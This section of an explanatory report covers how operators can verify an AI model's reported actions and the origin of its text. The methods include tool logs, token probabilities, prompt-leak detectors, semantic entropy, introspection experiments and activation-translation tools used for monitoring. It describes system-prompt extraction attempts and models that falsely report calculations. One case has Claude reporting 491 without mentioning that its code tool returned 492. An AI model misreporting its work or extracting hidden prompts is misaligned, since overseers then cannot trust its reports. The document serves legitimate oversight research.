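The operator can check a reported action against the logs of the software that runs the model's tools. Each entry should give the command, the time and the output. The software must write the logs itself, because a model that generates a false report of a calculation can also generate a false log of it. If the logs cover every tool and don't contain the reported command, the model didn't run it. A developer who connects their own tools to a model has these logs, but a user of an ordinary chatbot usually has to rely on what the operator chooses to show.

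## Evidence from token probabilities and activations

Logs can show which commands a model ran, but not how it came to write a particular passage. Someone who runs the model can examine the calculation that produced the passage, including the probability of each token and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers used to compute those probabilities. Anyone can record both by running an open model on their own computer. For a closed model, usually only the company that runs it can record them, although some APIs return the probabilities of a few tokens.

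### Copied, recalled or composed

Whoever runs a model can also read its full context, so the first step is to search the context for the passage. A match usually means that the model copied it, but a stock phrase could appear in both by coincidence. To check, the tester removes the system prompt and calculates how probable the same passage is without it. PromptKeeper compares probabilities in a similar way to detect leaks. Here are some hypothetical results:

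| Passage in the reply | Average token probability with the prompt | Without the prompt | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send refunds over £150 to staff" | 98% | 30% | Copied from the prompt |
| Forty lines of a well-known software licence | 99% | 99% | Recalled from training |
| "This assistant's codename is Bluebird" | 35% | 35% | Composed |

Each average is a geometric mean, so raising it to the power of the number of tokens gives the probability of the whole passage. If the refund rule has ten tokens, it is (0.98 ÷ 0.30)¹⁰ ≈ 140,000 times as probable with the prompt as without it.

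A rise in a passage's probability isn't enough to show that the passage appears in the context. For example, the prompt "You work for a travel company" would make a refund rule more probable, even though it contains no such rule.

Probabilities are less useful for separating recall from invention. A passage that is highly probable without the prompt may come from a memorised document, or the model may invent it every time. The exposure metric helps only with strings the tester already knows. Even if a key was memorised, it may be only a sample key. A long match in the training data is better evidence of recall.

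### What an experiment on repetition shows

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RepeatLeakage*, tried to show that a model repeating text relies on its context and not on knowledge in its weights. They presented the work at AAAI, a leading AI conference. They gave three open models short factual statements and questions, such as "The capital of France is". In one task the model had to supply the answer, and in the other it had to repeat the text. They ran each task in three ways:

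1. They ran the model normally.
2. They added random noise to the numbers representing one noun, such as "France".
3. They kept the noise but replaced the noun's activations in one layer with those from the normal run. They did this for each layer in turn and averaged the results.

Their measure of accuracy was the probability that the model assigned to the correct first token. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on 100 statements from a collection called Known Facts:

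| Task | Normal | With noise | Partly restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the statement | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.718 |
| Recalling the fact | 0.923 | 0.404 | 0.628 |

Noise reduced accuracy by 0.058 for repetition and 0.519 for recall. Most of the other results had a similar pattern, but on a collection of questions, noise raised Qwen2's repetition accuracy from 0.527 to 0.709. Peng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 had trouble distinguishing requests to repeat a question from requests to answer it. Noise may have made repetition more likely by making an answer less likely.

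The large difference between the tasks is partly due to the experiment's design. To score well at repeating "The capital of France is", the model only has to produce "The", and the researchers never added noise to the first token. To recall the capital, the model needs to know which country the statement is about, and the researchers added noise to that kind of word.

The small gain from restoring activations in repetition also doesn't show that repetition makes no use of the weights. Restoration recovered 0.028 of the 0.058 lost in repetition (49%) and 0.225 of the 0.519 lost in recall (43%), so the gain in repetition was smaller only because less had been lost. A better test would be to have the model repeat "The capital of France is Rome". A model that copies would write "Rome", while one that relies on what it learned in training might write "Paris".

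Experiments with known system prompts show that models can copy from their context. Peng and colleagues go further and trust text that a model presents as a repetition of its prompt. But their validation experiment always gave the model something to repeat, so it can't show how often a model produces such text when there is nothing to repeat.

The experiment didn't measure how often the model invents a prompt when it has none, and the method's value depends on that rate. A control would make the same request of the same model with no earlier text in its context. Suppose the model produces a prompt in 95 of 100 conversations when it has one and invents one in 60 of 100 when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6, and a tester who started at 50% would become 61% confident that the model had a hidden prompt. If the model invents a prompt in only five of 100 conversations,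 the ratio is 19 and the tester's confidence rises to 95%.

### Uncertainty over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed another way to use a model's probabilities. A model can express one answer in many ways, which makes each wording improbable even when the model always gives the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore measures how much the meaning varies. The tester collects several answers to a question, and a language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is then

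H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The researchers could also weight the answers by their token probabilities.

Suppose a tester asks a travel company's chatbot ten times what refund it can approve without staff. Five answers mean £150, three mean £100 and two mean £200. The entropy is

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits

If all ten answers mean £150, the entropy is zero, even if each is worded differently. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

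Zero entropy doesn't show that the limit is real, because the model may have copied £150 from a decoy or invented the same figure ten times. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch answers that vary arbitrarily, which they distinguished from errors that a model makes consistently because of its training. Semantic entropy therefore has the same weakness as the consistency test, although it handles differences in wording better.

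A low temperature also reduces the entropy. In the earlier example of the invented name "Nova", the entropy falls from 0.97 bits at a temperature of 1 to 0.12 bits at 0.1. High entropy can mislead too. A chatbot that correctly gives its limit in half its replies and refuses in the other half has an entropy of one bit if the tester counts refusals as a separate meaning.

### A signal of an attempted leak

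*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) uses token probabilities to detect requests for hidden text. Its detector, LeakGauge, adds a fixed sentence after the user's message, worded as if the model were announcing that it will give its system prompt. LeakGauge records the probability the model assigns to each token in that sentence, and a small neural network turns those probabilities into a risk score between 0 and 1. All this happens before the model starts its reply.

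The researchers tested LeakGauge on 11 open models. They measured how often it ranked a random attack above a random ordinary question, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For system prompts, the scores ranged from 0.944 to 0.991 even when both the attack and the prompt were new to the detector.

These scores show that LeakGauge is good at recognising attempts, but they don't show whether any resulting text is genuine. The detector calculates its score before the model replies, so the score is the same whether the model then reveals its prompt, invents one or refuses. Every test sample also contained protected text, so the results can't show whether an attack on a model with nothing to reveal would score lower.

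A second version of the detector adds the first 20 tokens of the real protected text instead of the general announcement. This version is closer to a test of copying, but the operator must already know the text. It was also worse at recognising attacks, scoring from 0.813 to 0.962 in the same test.

### Whether models can report their own activations

A model that could accurately report its internal states could help settle where a passage came from. Lindsey tested this ability by inserting concepts into the activations of Claude models. To represent a concept such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about that word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Adding the difference to the model's activations injects the concept without changing the text in the context. A success rate means little without the false-positive rate, which is how often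 the model reports an injection when there was none.

Other researchers have run similar tests on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* studied Gemma 3 27B before and after post-training, and with its tendency to refuse removed. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into a model's processing of earlier text and then asked the model about them, with and without an explanation of how a model might detect them. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models for the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked models to say which of ten positions in a text had been changed, or to answer "none".

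| Test | Success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best settings | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B after post-training, moderate injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| 32-billion-parameter model, simple question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, with an explanation | 39.9% | About 0.8% |
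| Models trained for the task | Up to 95.5% | 0% |
| Three open models, choosing among ten positions | 44–66% | 11–37% |

The rows measure different things. Claude had to name the injected concept, while the Gemma figures from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) count only whether the model noticed an injection. After post-training, Gemma noticed the injection and correctly named the concept 4.6% of the time. The early version of Gemma correctly reported many injections only because it often answered "yes" whether or not there was one.

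For a model like Opus 4.1, a report of an injection is much stronger evidence than a denial. With no false positives in 100 trials, the true false-positive rate could still be about 3%. The model correctly reports about 20% of injections, so a correct report has a likelihood ratio of at least about 0.20 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 7. It reports nothing in about 80% of trials with an injection and in almost all trials without one, so the lack of a report hardly changes the odds. The Gemma results suggest that training a model to deny having thoughts also contributes to missed injections.

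Small details of a test can greatly affect its results. Zou and colleagues labeled the ten positions with digits, letters or words. When the labels were letters in alphabetical order, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported a change in about 3% of the trials that had none. When the labels were digits in random order, it did so in 87%.

A model may also detect a change without being able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no false positives in 30 trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model, but both models often named the wrong concept.

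Judging a disclosure depends most on whether the model can tell the effects of its context from changes inside it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added an option to name the prompt as the cause, the Llama model still did no better than chance overall, and the Qwen model mostly reported no interference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may simply detect that something is unusual.

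Singh and colleagues also re-examined a claim that models can report whether stored knowledge or a statement in the context influences them more. The original experiment asked models to predict a measure of this influence from examples. A simple classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", generally did at least as well as the models. The models could therefore have made their predictions without examining their internal states.

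*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar confusion in a model that processes images. When researchers injected a concept into the model, it often said the concept was visible in the picture.

Lindsey's results are more favourable to introspection. Claude models could copy a sentence while separately naming a concept that Lindsey had injected into their processing of it. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model therefore used its earlier activations, but it could still be wrong about whether it had written the word.

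A review of the field, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states mixed. It cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own token probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. A tester who needs the probabilities should record them directly, because the model's account of them may be wrong.

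### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also use a separate tool to describe a model's activations instead of relying on the model's own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from two modified copies of the model being studied. The first copy turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

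One of their tests shows how such a tool can help trace an answer. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that instead of the code tool's result. A separate method that estimates how internal features affect an answer supported this explanation. A user who saw only the reply would probably have assumed that 491 came from the code tool.

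The tool can also invent details, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true statements. Its description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than specific ones. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. But nearby tokens share much of the same context, so these repetitions aren't independent evidence.

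Removing a single true claim from a description led to a worse reconstruction, on average, than removing a single false one, but the differences were too noisy to verify individual claims.

A description from the tool such as "customer service rules" may be a useful clue about what the model was processing. If the tool's output includes a refund limit of £150, the tester should look for that figure in the context.

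Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that filters out some misleading words. The lens could show that refunds were relevant to the calculation, but not whether a refund rule came from the prompt or the weights.

In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's researchers are giving such methods more attention. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but its researchers don't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
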